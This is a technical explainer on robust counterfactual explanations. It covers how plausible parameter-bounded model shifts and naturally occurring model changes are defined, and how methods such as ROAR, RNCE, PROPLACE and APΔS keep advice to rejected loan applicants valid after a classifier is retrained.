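# What counts as a small change to a classifier: plausible and naturally occurring model changes in robust counterfactual explanations

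## Why does a small change to a model need a definition?

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for an automated decision to go the other way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for machine learning. In its example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the lender would have offered the loan on an income of £45,000. The explanation covers only how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, so nobody has to describe the inside of the model, which may hold millions of interacting variables.

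Such statements have come up in court, in an Austrian case where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate in such cases to tell the person to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

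Wachter and colleagues saw three uses for counterfactual explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it, and working out what to change to get a better one. Retraining the model does not undermine the first two uses, because the statement about £45,000 remains true of the model that made the decision. But an applicant who treats the statement as advice needs it to be true of whichever model the lender is using when they reapply. Wachter and colleagues therefore limited the advice to settings that vary little over time and to models "artificially frozen" for the individual. They added that a lender could promise by contract to honour the advice for a set period.

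Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, note that always honouring old advice may have unfavourable consequences for a bank. Leofante (2023), in the lecture *Robust Explainable AI*, describes a dilemma between trusting the old counterfactual, which new data may contradict, and discarding it, which upsets the customer. Researchers working on robust counterfactual explanations try to avoid this dilemma by choosing advice that will still work after the model changes. No advice can work after every change, since a lender could switch to a model that rejects everyone. A guarantee can therefore cover only changes that are small in some sense, and researchers disagree about which sense.

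### The applicant, the advice and the retrained model

Write m for the lender's classifier, the base model. It turns the facts about an applicant into a score from 0 to 1, and the lender accepts at 0.5 or above. The rejected application is the explained input, x, so m(x) is below 0.5. The counterfactual, x', is a changed version of x with m(x') at 0.5 or above. A counterfactual is valid for a model if that model places it in the desired class. By construction x' is valid for m. What the applicant needs to know is whether it will also be valid for M, the changed model that replaces m. (The threshold stays at 0.5 here, although Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that it can move too when many people follow their advice and compete for a limited number of loans.)

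The literature uses these letters and names inconsistently. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) summarises one definition of small change by saying that the new model must behave similarly "around the input being explained", which, read literally, means x. But that definition comes from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), which uses x for the counterfactual in its main theorem. Leofante's slides also use x for the counterfactual, and x with a subscript F for the original case. The difference matters because an applicant who follows the advice gets the loan if M behaves like m around the counterfactual, while similar behaviour around the original application means only that an applicant who changes nothing is still turned down. From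 here on, "explained input" always means x and "counterfactual" means x'.

Suppose now that the lender retrains its model while the applicant is raising their income. A neural network computes its score from parameters, which are weights and biases fitted to past cases during training. Retraining produces new parameters. Hamman and colleagues list some ordinary reasons for retraining, including a few additional data points, different training settings, and a move to another type of model.

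Training a network twice on the same data with the same settings can produce two different networks, because training is partly random. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes the random choices. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied three of these choices separately: the starting values of the weights, the order in which training cases arrive, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For each, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source of randomness.

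Model multiplicity, also called the Rashomon effect, occurs when many different models perform about equally well on the same data. Two models that are each right about 90% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. Apicella and colleagues measured this disagreement by taking all networks within a set tolerance of the best accuracy and counting the cases on which at least two of them gave different answers. New starting weights often produced more disagreement than the other sources of randomness, even though fewer of those networks came within the tolerance. So the number of good models does not reliably indicate how often they disagree about a person. The count of disputed cases is weak evidence of how likely any one replacement model is to change a decision, because a single dissenting network is enough to mark a case as disputed.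 But it does show why a lender cannot assume that a retrained model with the same accuracy will make the same decision about a given person.

### Why the closest counterfactual is fragile

Most methods look for the counterfactual that requires the applicant to change the least. Formally, they choose x' to minimise the distance ‖x − x'‖ subject to m(x') ≥ 0.5. This puts x' on the decision boundary, the line between rejection and acceptance. Because a network's score varies continuously with its input, any counterfactual scoring above 0.5 has a point slightly nearer to x that also scores at least 0.5. The closest counterfactual must therefore score exactly 0.5, or slightly above it in practice, which leaves little or no margin for changes to the model.

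An invented lender that looks only at income makes this concrete. With income in thousands of pounds, let the base model be

m(income) = σ(0.1 × income − 4.5),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The applicant on £30,000 scores 0.18. The closest counterfactual is £45,000, which scores exactly 0.5. Retraining now shifts the constant from −4.5 to −4.6. Nobody's score moves by more than 0.025, and the only people whose decision changes are those who earn at least £45,000 but less than £46,000. The advice has sent the applicant into precisely that strip. They come back with £45,000, score 0.475, and the lender turns them down again.

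A counterfactual's position relative to the data also affects whether it survives a model change. The data manifold is the region of input space where realistic cases lie; an applicant with a very high income and no bank account would probably fall outside it. Hamman and colleagues report that closest counterfactuals often land far from this region. They also retrained networks from different starting weights on a small artificial dataset, and the decision boundary moved a lot where data were sparse and little where data were dense. Training corrects errors on the cases in the dataset, so it constrains the score little where there are few cases. A counterfactual can therefore be fragile both because it sits on the boundary and because that part of the boundary can move a lot when the model is retrained.

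Aiming for a higher income would help in the invented example, where £50,000 scores 0.62 before the retraining and 0.60 after. This works because the model has a single boundary, and every extra pound takes the applicant further from it. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that this reasoning fails for neural networks, even ones with a single hidden layer. Such a network can have several stretches of boundary, so moving away from one may bring the applicant closer to another. In their experiments on deep networks, some counterfactuals that required larger changes failed more often than ones that required smaller changes. Larger changes also mean more work for the applicant. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) contains an early theoretical account of the trade-off between the work that advice requires and the probability that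 a model update invalidates it.

### What "survives model changes" leaves open

The survey by Jiang and colleagues gives the general requirement that x' should keep its class whenever the change to the model is "sufficiently small". The same words appear in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). This requirement cannot be checked until someone specifies which changed models are allowed and whether x' must be valid for all of them or only for most.

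Which models are allowed depends partly on the time span. In Leofante's version of the loan example, the model is updated several times between the advice and the new application. If one retraining moves each parameter by at most δ, three retrainings can move it by as much as 3δ, so a guarantee that covers one update may not cover all the updates made before the applicant reapplies.

As for all or most, let 𝓜 be the set of allowed models. The strict version is

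M(x') ≥ 0.5 for every M in 𝓜.

The looser version needs a probability distribution Q over changed models and a tolerated failure rate α:

Pr(M(x') ≥ 0.5) ≥ 1 − α, with M drawn from Q.

Suppose the lender could end up with any of 100 models, all equally likely, and 95 of them accept x'. The counterfactual fails the strict test but passes the looser one at α = 0.1. Jiang and colleagues (2022) adopted the strict reading, while Hamman and colleagues treat M as random and require validity with high probability. The strict guarantee covers unlikely models as well as likely ones, but it may require a larger change from the applicant. The looser guarantee is only as reliable as Q, and the applicant still faces a single model, which may reject x'. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) also proved, in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, that exact checking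 is NP-complete for a standard set of bounded changes, which in practice rules out exact methods for large networks.

The set of allowed models determines whether x' can be required to survive all of them or only most. Suppose a lender allows every model whose predictions match the old ones on nearly all inputs. Hamman and colleagues show that no x' can survive all of these models. Changing the base model m only at or around x', so that the new score there is 1 − m(x'), gives a model that agrees with m almost everywhere but rejects the applicant who followed the advice. Hamman and colleagues call this a targeted change and distinguish it from ordinary retraining, which isn't aimed at a particular applicant. A lender could exclude targeted changes by requiring that no score anywhere moves by more than some ε. Then any x' with m(x') ≥ 0.5 + ε survives, but only because the lender has assumed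 in advance that the score at x' won't fall by more than ε.

### Three ways to measure a change

Researchers measure the size of a model change by its parameters, by its predictions, or by the process that caused it.

A parameter measure compares the weights and biases of the two models, for instance by the largest difference between any parameter in m and its counterpart in M. Both models must have the same architecture, because otherwise their parameters have no counterparts. A prediction measure compares the models' outputs on a set of cases, for instance by the average difference in score or the share of cases that change class. It works for any two models. A process measure specifies an event, such as retraining from a new seed or on data with some records deleted, and allows any model that event produces. Repeating the event many times gives a sample of changed models, which supplies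 the distribution Q that the looser kind of promise needs.

The measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Here are three possible replacements for the invented income model, with the advice still at £45,000.

| Model | Weight | Constant | Largest parameter movement | Income needed | Score at £45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | −4.5 | – | £45,000 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.1 | −4.6 | 0.1 | £46,000 | 0.475 |
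| B | 0.098 | −4.5 | 0.002 | about £45,900 | 0.478 |
| C | 0.2 | −9.0 | 4.5 | £45,000 | 0.500 |

Model B is by far the closest to the base model in its parameters, yet it invalidates the advice, while model C is the furthest away and changes no decisions. Prediction measures also give different results for model C, because no applicant changes class but some scores move by as much as 0.15.

Two definitions dominate the literature. A plausible model shift, as Jiang and colleagues defined it in 2022, keeps the architecture and limits how far the parameters move. (The same literature uses "plausibility" for how realistic a counterfactual looks, which is unrelated.) A naturally occurring model change, as Hamman and colleagues defined it, lets the parameters move freely and limits how much predictions vary on realistic data. A third option, based on model multiplicity, is to allow any model that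 fits the data almost as well as the best one, as the method in *ElliCE* (2026) does.

How robust a counterfactual appears can depend heavily on what counts as a small change to the model. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) generated each counterfactual once, then tested it against models that had changed in different ways. On a breast cancer dataset, counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues, which is not designed for robustness, stayed valid 96% of the time when the parameters received small random perturbations, but 50% of the time when the network was retrained from a new seed. A developer could therefore publish either figure alone to describe the same counterfactuals. Both figures are also averages over many counterfactuals and many changed models. An average of 50% could mean that half the counterfactuals always survive or that each survives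 half the time, and an applicant who receives one counterfactual cannot tell which.

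## What does a bound on the parameters guarantee?

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method for finding counterfactuals that survive a change of model. Recourse here means advice that a rejected person can act on. They argued that organisations update their models regularly, so any one update is likely to be small, and they expressed "small" as a limit on how far the parameters move. Jiang and colleagues (2022) adopted the same kind of limit and introduced a way to prove that a particular counterfactual stays valid under every change within it.

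### ROAR and the worst allowed change

Many ordinary methods choose x' to minimise

ℓ(m(x'), 1) + λ c(x, x').

The loss ℓ is small when the base model scores x' close to 1, c measures how much the applicant has to change, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method of Upadhyay and colleagues, ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), uses the loss under the worst model in an allowed set Δ instead:

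minimise over x': max over M in Δ of ℓ(M(x'), 1) + λ c(x, x').

ROAR starts its search at x. It finds the allowed model that gives the current x' the largest loss, then moves x' slightly in the direction that lowers the objective under that model. It repeats these two steps until the objective no longer improves.

For a linear model the first step needs only a formula. Suppose the model's score is σ(w·x' + b), where w·x' + b is the raw score, and suppose every coefficient and the constant can move by up to δ. The worst model moves each of them against the applicant, which gives a raw score of

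w·x' + b − δ(|x'₁| + … + |x'ₙ| + 1).

Neural networks have no such formula. According to *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), ROAR depends on finding the worst model at each step, and for a general differentiable objective, gradient ascent finds only a local maximum. Upadhyay and colleagues avoid this problem by using LIME, a standard tool, to fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near x, and then bounding the changes to that model. In their tests on real data, the bound was 0.1, with continuous features rescaled to zero mean and unit variance.

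The bound therefore applies to the linear stand-in, not to the network's weights. A counterfactual can stay valid under every bounded change to the stand-in and still be invalid for the current network. In the 2026 benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, only 72.8% of the counterfactuals that ROAR returned on a wine-quality dataset were valid for the base network.

ROAR gives no certificate for linear models either. Its objective trades validity against effort, so a large λ can leave x' on the wrong side of the boundary for some allowed models. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) shows that the problem is also non-convex, even for linear models, so a gradient search may stop at a poor solution. The evidence for ROAR is empirical. When Upadhyay and colleagues trained new logistic regression models on later small-business loans, 98% of ROAR's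 counterfactuals remained valid, compared with 31% of those from the method of Wachter and colleagues.

### Plausible model shifts

Jiang and colleagues put the bound on the network itself. List the parameters of the base model m as θ₁, …, θ_d and those of a changed model M with the same architecture as θ'₁, …, θ'_d. The p-distance between the two models is

d_p(m, M) = (|θ₁ − θ'₁|ᵖ + … + |θ_d − θ'_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

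With p = 1 this is the sum of the parameters' movements, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. With p = ∞, which Jiang and colleagues use in their experiments, it is the largest movement of any parameter.

A model shift S is an operation that turns m into a different model with the same architecture. The set of plausible model shifts contains those that stay within a radius δ:

Δ = {S : d_p(m, S(m)) ≤ δ}.

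"A model in Δ" will mean a model that one of these shifts produces. The justification for the bound comes from Upadhyay and colleagues, who argued that a model retrained regularly on new data is "likely to see only small changes at each update". This assumption about how organisations retrain is more suitable when a lender adjusts its existing model than when it trains a new one from scratch.

How much change a given δ allows also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the invented lender's model has a weight of 0.1 per thousand pounds of income and a constant of −4.5, and both can move by up to δ. Every allowed model then approves an applicant whose income, in thousands of pounds, is at least (4.5 + δ)/(0.1 − δ). At δ = 0.01 that is about £50,100. At δ = 0.1 the weight can fall to zero, so no income is high enough. If the lender instead records income in tens of thousands of pounds,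 the weight becomes 1 and the original model's decisions stay the same, but at δ = 0.1 an income of about £51,100 is enough. Researchers usually rescale their features before choosing a radius, which removes this arbitrariness but makes the radius depend on the scaling.

### The certificate, step by step

The certificate adapts a technique that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, developed for a different purpose. They wanted to verify networks that control physical systems such as aircraft, and these can be too large to analyse directly. They merged groups of neurons to make a smaller network and gave it weights that were intervals instead of single numbers, wide enough to account for the merging. Jiang and colleagues leave the neurons alone and use the intervals to represent retraining:

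1. Replace each parameter θᵢ with the interval [θᵢ − δ, θᵢ + δ]. The result is the interval abstraction of m.
2. Feed x' through it, layer by layer, so that every node takes a range of values.
3. Read off the range of the final score, [l, u].
4. Certify x' if l is at least 0.5.

If u is below 0.5, the abstraction puts the input in class 0. If the range straddles 0.5, the class is undefined. A counterfactual that passes is Δ-robust, meaning valid for every model in Δ. (The 2022 definition also requires the explained input to keep its class, a condition that a later section examines.)

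*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with a two-feature logistic model, m(x) = σ(−x₁ + x₂), which has no constant term. The explained input is [0.7, 0.5]. With p = ∞ and δ = 0.1, the weight on x₁ can range from −1.1 to −0.9 and the weight on x₂ from 0.9 to 1.1. Both features are positive, so the lower ends of these intervals give the lowest raw score and the upper ends give the highest. For the point [0.7, 0.7], the lowest is −1.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.14 and the highest is 0.14.

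| Input | Score under m | Range of raw scores | Range of final scores | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.7, 0.5] | 0.450 | −0.320 to −0.080 | 0.421 to 0.480 | 0 |
| [0.7, 0.7] | 0.500 | −0.140 to 0.140 | 0.465 to 0.535 | undefined |
| [0.7, 0.86] | 0.540 | 0.004 to 0.316 | 0.501 to 0.578 | 1 |

The closest counterfactual that changes only x₂ is [0.7, 0.7], and it is not Δ-robust. The article gives its range as 0.45 to 0.53 and its class as 0. The lower end should be about 0.47, and the class is undefined by the article's own definition, because some allowed models accept the point and others reject it. Neither correction changes the conclusion. The point [0.7, 0.86] is Δ-robust, but only by a small margin.

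The smallest x₂ that passes follows from setting the lowest raw score to at least zero, which is the same as a final score of at least 0.5:

−(1 + δ) × 0.7 + (1 − δ) × x₂ ≥ 0, so x₂ ≥ 0.7(1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

This holds for δ below 1. At δ = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.856, so an applicant starting at 0.5 has to raise x₂ by 0.356 instead of 0.2, a 78% larger increase. At δ = 0.2 the threshold is 1.05. If x₂ is on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the article's experiments, no value of x₂ reaches that threshold while x₁ stays at 0.7.

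The threshold also depends on which numbers count as parameters. Adding a constant term of 0 to this model doesn't change its decisions. But if that term may also move by 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.856 to 0.967, and [0.7, 0.86] fails.

### When the intervals include too many models

With p = ∞, each parameter can move by up to δ independently of the others, so the intervals contain exactly the models in Δ. With any other p, they also contain models outside Δ. For example, with p = 2 and δ = 0.1, the two weights of the logistic model must stay within a circle of radius 0.1 around their old values, but the intervals describe the square around that circle. At a corner of the square, both weights have moved by 0.1, so the model is at a Euclidean distance of about 0.141 from the old one and lies outside Δ.

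The certificate remains correct, because a counterfactual that survives the whole square also survives the circle inside it. But the interval test can reject counterfactuals that every model in Δ accepts. At [0.7, 0.82], it finds a lowest raw score of −0.032 and so does not certify the point, although every model within Euclidean distance 0.1 gives the point a raw score of at least 0.012. The next table gives the smallest x₂ that all allowed models accept, with x₁ at 0.7 and δ at 0.1. The interval test requires an x₂ of at least 0.856 in every row.

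| p | What stays within 0.1 | Smallest x₂ that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of the movements | 0.778 |
| 2 | Euclidean distance | 0.807 |
| ∞ | Largest single movement | 0.856 |

The gap widens with the number of parameters. In a network with 10,000 parameters, each corner of the box lies at a Euclidean distance of 100δ from its centre, so for p = 2 the intervals include models far outside the bound.

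A smaller p lowers the combined loss and effort of robust advice because it allows fewer models at the same radius. Kyaw and colleagues compared their algorithm, with p = 1, to an earlier optimal algorithm for p = ∞, using logistic regression on German credit data. At a radius of 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the loss plus λ times the effort averaged 0.20 for p = 1 and 0.62 for p = ∞. The guarantee for p = 1 is weaker, however, since every model within the p = 1 bound also lies within the p = ∞ bound of the same radius.

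Kyaw and colleagues state their optimality theorem for every finite p, but their proof does not cover p = 2. It assumes that the worst model changes only one coefficient, which is correct for p = 1. Under p = 2, the worst model usually has changes in several coefficients. At [0.7, 0.8], for instance, moving one weight by 0.1 leaves the raw score at 0.02 or more, while spreading the same Euclidean distance over both weights lowers it to −0.006.

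### Computing the range for a network

In the logistic example, one line of arithmetic gives the lowest score. In a network with several hidden layers, plain interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide. One hidden node may feed two nodes in the next layer, and the calculation can use a high value of that node for one and a low value for the other, although no single model gives the node both values.

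Jiang and colleagues therefore write the calculation as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each node's value is a single unknown, which stays the same wherever the node feeds forward. The hidden nodes use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden node also has a second unknown, either 0 or 1, that records whether the node is on or off.

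Treating the weights as further unknowns would spoil the program, because multiplying an unknown weight by an unknown node value is not a linear operation. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal found a way round this. ReLU nodes never have negative values, so the lowest input a node can receive always comes from the lower ends of its weights and the highest always comes from the upper ends. Apart from the cut-off at zero, the value v of a node then has to satisfy

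Σ (W − δ)·v_prev + (B − δ) ≤ v ≤ Σ (W + δ)·v_prev + (B + δ),

where v_prev stands for the values in the previous layer, W for the weights and B for the node's bias. The weights have disappeared as unknowns, and Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that nothing is lost. The same reasoning has to hold for the input features, which is one reason why it matters that Jiang and colleagues rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. For a negative feature, the two ends of the weight interval would have to swap places.

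A solver then looks for the lowest possible value of the output node before σ. If it is zero or more, x' is Δ-robust. If it is negative and p = ∞, some model in Δ rejects x'. The on/off unknowns make the program slow to solve, in line with the hardness result by Marzari and colleagues.

With three or more classes, the lower end of the desired class's range must be at least as high as the upper end of every other class's range. This version of the test is more conservative because the two ends may come from different models, so it can fail even when every model in Δ predicts the desired class.

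### Finding a counterfactual that passes

The test checks a counterfactual but does not produce one. The 2022 paper combined it with existing methods for generating counterfactuals. If a counterfactual fails the test, the method generates a more distant one, and the test is run again. This procedure may reach its limit on attempts before it finds a counterfactual that passes.

RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), from the 2024 article, searches the training data instead. It collects the training points that the base model places in the desired class and tests them in order of distance from x, nearest first, until one passes. It can also test all the points first and keep a list of those that pass, which saves time when many applicants need explanations. An optional last step moves the chosen point in a straight line towards x as long as it still passes.

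Suppose the training data for the logistic model contain [0.7, 0.8] and [0.6, 0.8]. The first is nearer to the applicant at [0.7, 0.5], but its x₂ of 0.8 is below the 0.856 required when x₁ is 0.7. When x₁ is 0.6, the required value is 0.733, so [0.6, 0.8] passes and RNCE returns it. The optional step could then move it about 15% of the way back towards the applicant.

RNCE always finds a Δ-robust counterfactual if the training data contain one. Because it starts from real cases, its counterfactuals also tend to describe realistic applicants. Larger radii make the search slower because more points fail the robustness check, and each failure means solving another program. On a dataset of home-equity loan applications, Jiang and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to explain 20 cases at a radius of 0.02 and about 11 minutes at 0.04.

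*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) introduces PROPLACE, which looks for closer counterfactuals between x and several Δ-robust training points. It finds the closest x' that the base model accepts, then the model in Δ that scores this x' lowest. It adds that model to a list, finds the closest x' that every model on the list accepts, and repeats this until every model in Δ accepts x'. This resembles ROAR's alternation, but PROPLACE works on the network itself and stops only when x' is Δ-robust. Like RNCE, it requires at least one Δ-robust training point. The number of rounds has a proven finite limit, but that limit grows exponentially with the number of features.

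### Choosing the radius

A certificate's usefulness depends on its radius, δ. If δ is too small, the next model will fall outside the bound, and if it is too large, the advice becomes difficult or impossible to follow. Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to choose δ in their 2024 article.

The first suits a lender that retrains incrementally, starting from the current parameters and running a few more training steps on new data. The lender does this several times with samples of new data and measures how far the parameters move. If it knows how quickly new data arrive, it could also choose a radius for a given period of time. Jiang and colleagues used the largest movement across five retrained models in 2022 and the average across five in 2024. Unless all five models moved equally far, at least one moved farther than the average and lies outside the bound, so the certificate doesn't cover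 all the models used to set it.

The second way to choose δ is for lenders that retrain from scratch. Jiang and colleagues concede that the distance between the old and new parameters "can be arbitrarily large" in this case, which makes a realistic upper bound impossible, so they tune δ instead. They train several new models from scratch, generate Δ-robust counterfactuals for a held-out set of cases at a very small δ, and check whether all the new models accept every counterfactual. If not, they raise δ and repeat the process, keeping the first value that passes.

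The tuned radii were much smaller than the measured ones. On a consumer credit dataset, the measured radius was 0.091 and the tuned radius was 0.02, even though full retraining can move parameters further than incremental retraining does. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign that Δ-robustness is conservative, because a counterfactual that stays valid under the worst small change can also stay valid under many larger changes in less harmful directions.

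But after tuning, δ becomes a safety margin that worked on ten retrained models, which need not lie inside Δ. The proof still holds for models within 0.02 of the base model. For a model trained from scratch, the lender has only the validation results and must assume that the new model will resemble those ten.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate holds for any new parameters within the bound, whether they result from ordinary retraining, rounding errors or deliberate sabotage. A lender could not turn away one particular returning applicant by adjusting parameters within δ. No counterfactual has this protection under the looser reading of small change, which only requires predictions to match on nearly all inputs.

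This guarantee is strong, but it also has to cover models that no lender would use, because the definition of Δ doesn't require a model to predict well. The worst model for x' may be one in which every parameter has shifted in the direction that hurts this one applicant.

The certificate does not cover models outside the bound. Adding even one neuron or input feature changes the architecture, so the guarantee no longer applies. *ElliCE* criticises methods of this kind for relying on computationally heavy mixed-integer solvers or protecting only the neighbourhood of a single model, when equally good models may lie elsewhere. The guarantee also requires that the threshold stay at 0.5 and that the applicant follow the advice exactly. In the logistic example, [0.7, 0.86] passes, but an applicant who reaches only [0.7, 0.85] has no guarantee.

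A lender can at least check whether the guarantee applies by measuring the distance between the old and new parameters after retraining. Jiang and colleagues suggest in the 2022 paper that a bank could use this check to tell when a model has moved too far. A distance above the bound doesn't necessarily make the counterfactual invalid, since the new model may still accept it.

Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how often that happens. RNCE's counterfactuals stayed valid for 97.9% to 99.2% of the retrained and redesigned models, depending on the dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to their retraining procedures, not to the certificate, and warn that retraining differently could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. Choosing training points does not fully explain the result either. A plain nearest-neighbour method, which also returns training points but does not test them, was nearly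 as robust on the breast cancer dataset but 12 to 18 percentage points less robust on the other three. It moved applicants about as far as the robust methods did.

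## What if only most of the bounded changes must be survived?

A counterfactual x' is not Δ-robust if even one model in Δ rejects it, however unlikely that model is. Marzari and colleagues keep the bound on the parameters but require only that a large share of the models within it, such as 99.5%, accept x'. They relax the test because the strict version is slow on large networks and can reject counterfactuals that nearly every allowed model would accept.

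### Why the strict test is hard

The first reason relies on Marzari and colleagues' proof that exact checking is NP-complete. An exact check takes a network, an input x' and a radius, and determines whether Δ contains two models that classify x' differently. The base model accepts its own counterfactual, so this is equivalent to checking whether any model in Δ rejects it.

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here a solution is a list of new parameters, each within δ of its old value. To check it, we run x' through the network with those parameters and see whether the network rejects x'. Finding such a list may be much harder than checking it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it since the question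 appeared in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a puzzle already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is a logical formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C),

and the task is to make the whole formula true by choosing true or false for each letter. Setting A to true and the other two to false works here. With 50 letters there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and nobody knows a method that avoids a very long search on every formula.

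Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, give a cleaner version of the proof. They turn any such formula into a network, a counterfactual and a radius, in four steps:

1. Each letter becomes a switch. A constant input of 1 reaches a ReLU node through a weight that can lie anywhere from −δ to δ, and a second weight of about 1/δ scales up the result. If the first weight is zero or negative, the switch gives 0, which stands for false. If it is δ, the switch can give 1, which stands for true.
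2. Further nodes imitate "not", "or" and "and", so that the network works out whether the formula is true. Another group of nodes detects switches stuck between 0 and 1.
3. The final score falls below 0.5 only if every switch is close to 0 or 1 and the formula is true.
4. In the base model, every weight sits in the middle of its interval. All the switches are therefore at 0, and every letter is false. The proof uses only formulas that are false in this case, which are no easier to solve in general, so the base model accepts x'.

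A model in Δ that rejects x' then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast, exact robustness test for all networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The other weights in the network can also move by δ, which makes true and false harder to distinguish, so the proof keeps δ at 1/12 or below to ensure that neither can be mistaken for the other.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks, including ones built to encode a puzzle, so a particular lender's network may still be easy to check. The solver that Jiang and colleagues use finishes on small trained networks. But no exact method can be fast on every network unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Marzari and colleagues show that computing the exact share of models that accept x' is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, but sampling can estimate the share.

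### How many models to draw

Their method is called APΔS (Approximate Plausible Δ-Shift). To test a radius δ, it draws n models from Δ by moving every parameter at random by up to δ. The counterfactual passes if all n models assign it the desired class.

To see how large n must be, suppose that less than a share R of the models in Δ accept x'. One random model then accepts it with probability below R, and n independent ones all accept it with probability below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ to the largest tolerable chance of such a false pass, 1 − α, gives

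1 − Rⁿ = α, so n = ln(1 − α) / ln R.

Here α is the confidence level, not the tolerated failure rate as before, which is now 1 − R. For R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, n is about 1,378. If that many sampled models all accept x', the lender can state with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the models in Δ accept it. The share that rejects it is then at most 0.005. Both versions of the paper print 0.05, which makes the guarantee look ten times weaker than it is.

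The number of draws, n, depends mostly on R and not at all on the size of the network. Covering 99.9% of the models takes about 6,900 draws, and covering 99.99% takes about 69,000. Confidence has a smaller effect, since cutting the chance of a false pass from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles n.

APΔS also searches for the largest radius that passes. It starts at 0.0001 and returns zero if any draw rejects x' at that radius. Otherwise it doubles the radius until a draw rejects x', then halves the gap between the largest radius that has passed and the smallest that has failed until the gap is at most 0.0001. If the answer lies between 0.0512 and 0.1024, this takes 20 tests and about 27,600 draws, each of which needs only one run of the network.

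However, the search weakens the stated confidence, because the formula gives the chance of a false pass in only one test. Over 20 tests, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 2%. A lender could bring that chance back to 0.1% by drawing about 1,980 models per test instead of 1,378.

Because APΔS only has to run the network, it works for architectures that the mixed-integer program cannot represent. Marzari and colleagues tried it on TabNet, a network for tabular data that uses attention to select features at each step. Finding each counterfactual took 5 to 11 seconds on average for TabNets with roughly 31,000 to 41,000 parameters, and the time grew about linearly in a further test with up to 126,000 parameters.

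They also checked the method on a network small enough to analyse almost completely, with one input, two hidden nodes and four weights. For R = 0.9 and 100,000 draws per test, APΔS returned a radius of 0.115. They then repeatedly split the set of models within that radius and applied the interval certificate to each piece. After seven rounds, the certificate proved x' valid throughout about 92% of the pieces and left ten undecided. Even if every model in those ten rejected x', more than 90% of the models would still accept it. This check was lenient, though, because when 100,000 draws all accept x', the same formula supports a share above 99.99%, well over the 90% target.

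### Why sampled radii are larger

Marzari and colleagues compared the largest radius APΔS accepts with the largest the strict test can certify. The table gives averages for R = 0.995 and α = 0.999.

| Dataset | Worst-case radius | Sampled radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.109 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| Small-business loans | 0.108 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| Consumer credit | 0.054 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| Air pollution (no2) | 0.021 | 0.06 | 2.9 |

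The sampled radius is larger than the worst-case radius on all four datasets, but only the size of the gap is informative. At any radius where every model accepts x', every sampled model accepts it too, so for a given counterfactual APΔS cannot return a radius more than 0.0001 below the worst-case one.

A linear model shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the raw score is a weighted sum of 100 features, each equal to 1 at x', and x' clears the threshold by 1. In the worst case, all 100 weights fall by δ, which lowers the score by 100δ. The strict test therefore allows a radius of only 0.01.

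Random changes mostly cancel out. If each weight moves by an independent amount spread evenly between −δ and δ, each movement has variance δ²/3. The total change in the score then has a standard deviation of

√(100 × δ²/3) ≈ 5.8δ.

At δ = 0.05 this is 0.29, so a model rejects x' only if its output is almost three and a half standard deviations below the average. About 1 model in 4,000 does, so there is roughly a 70% chance that all 1,378 sampled models accept x'. APΔS would typically return a radius of about 0.05, five times the worst-case radius.

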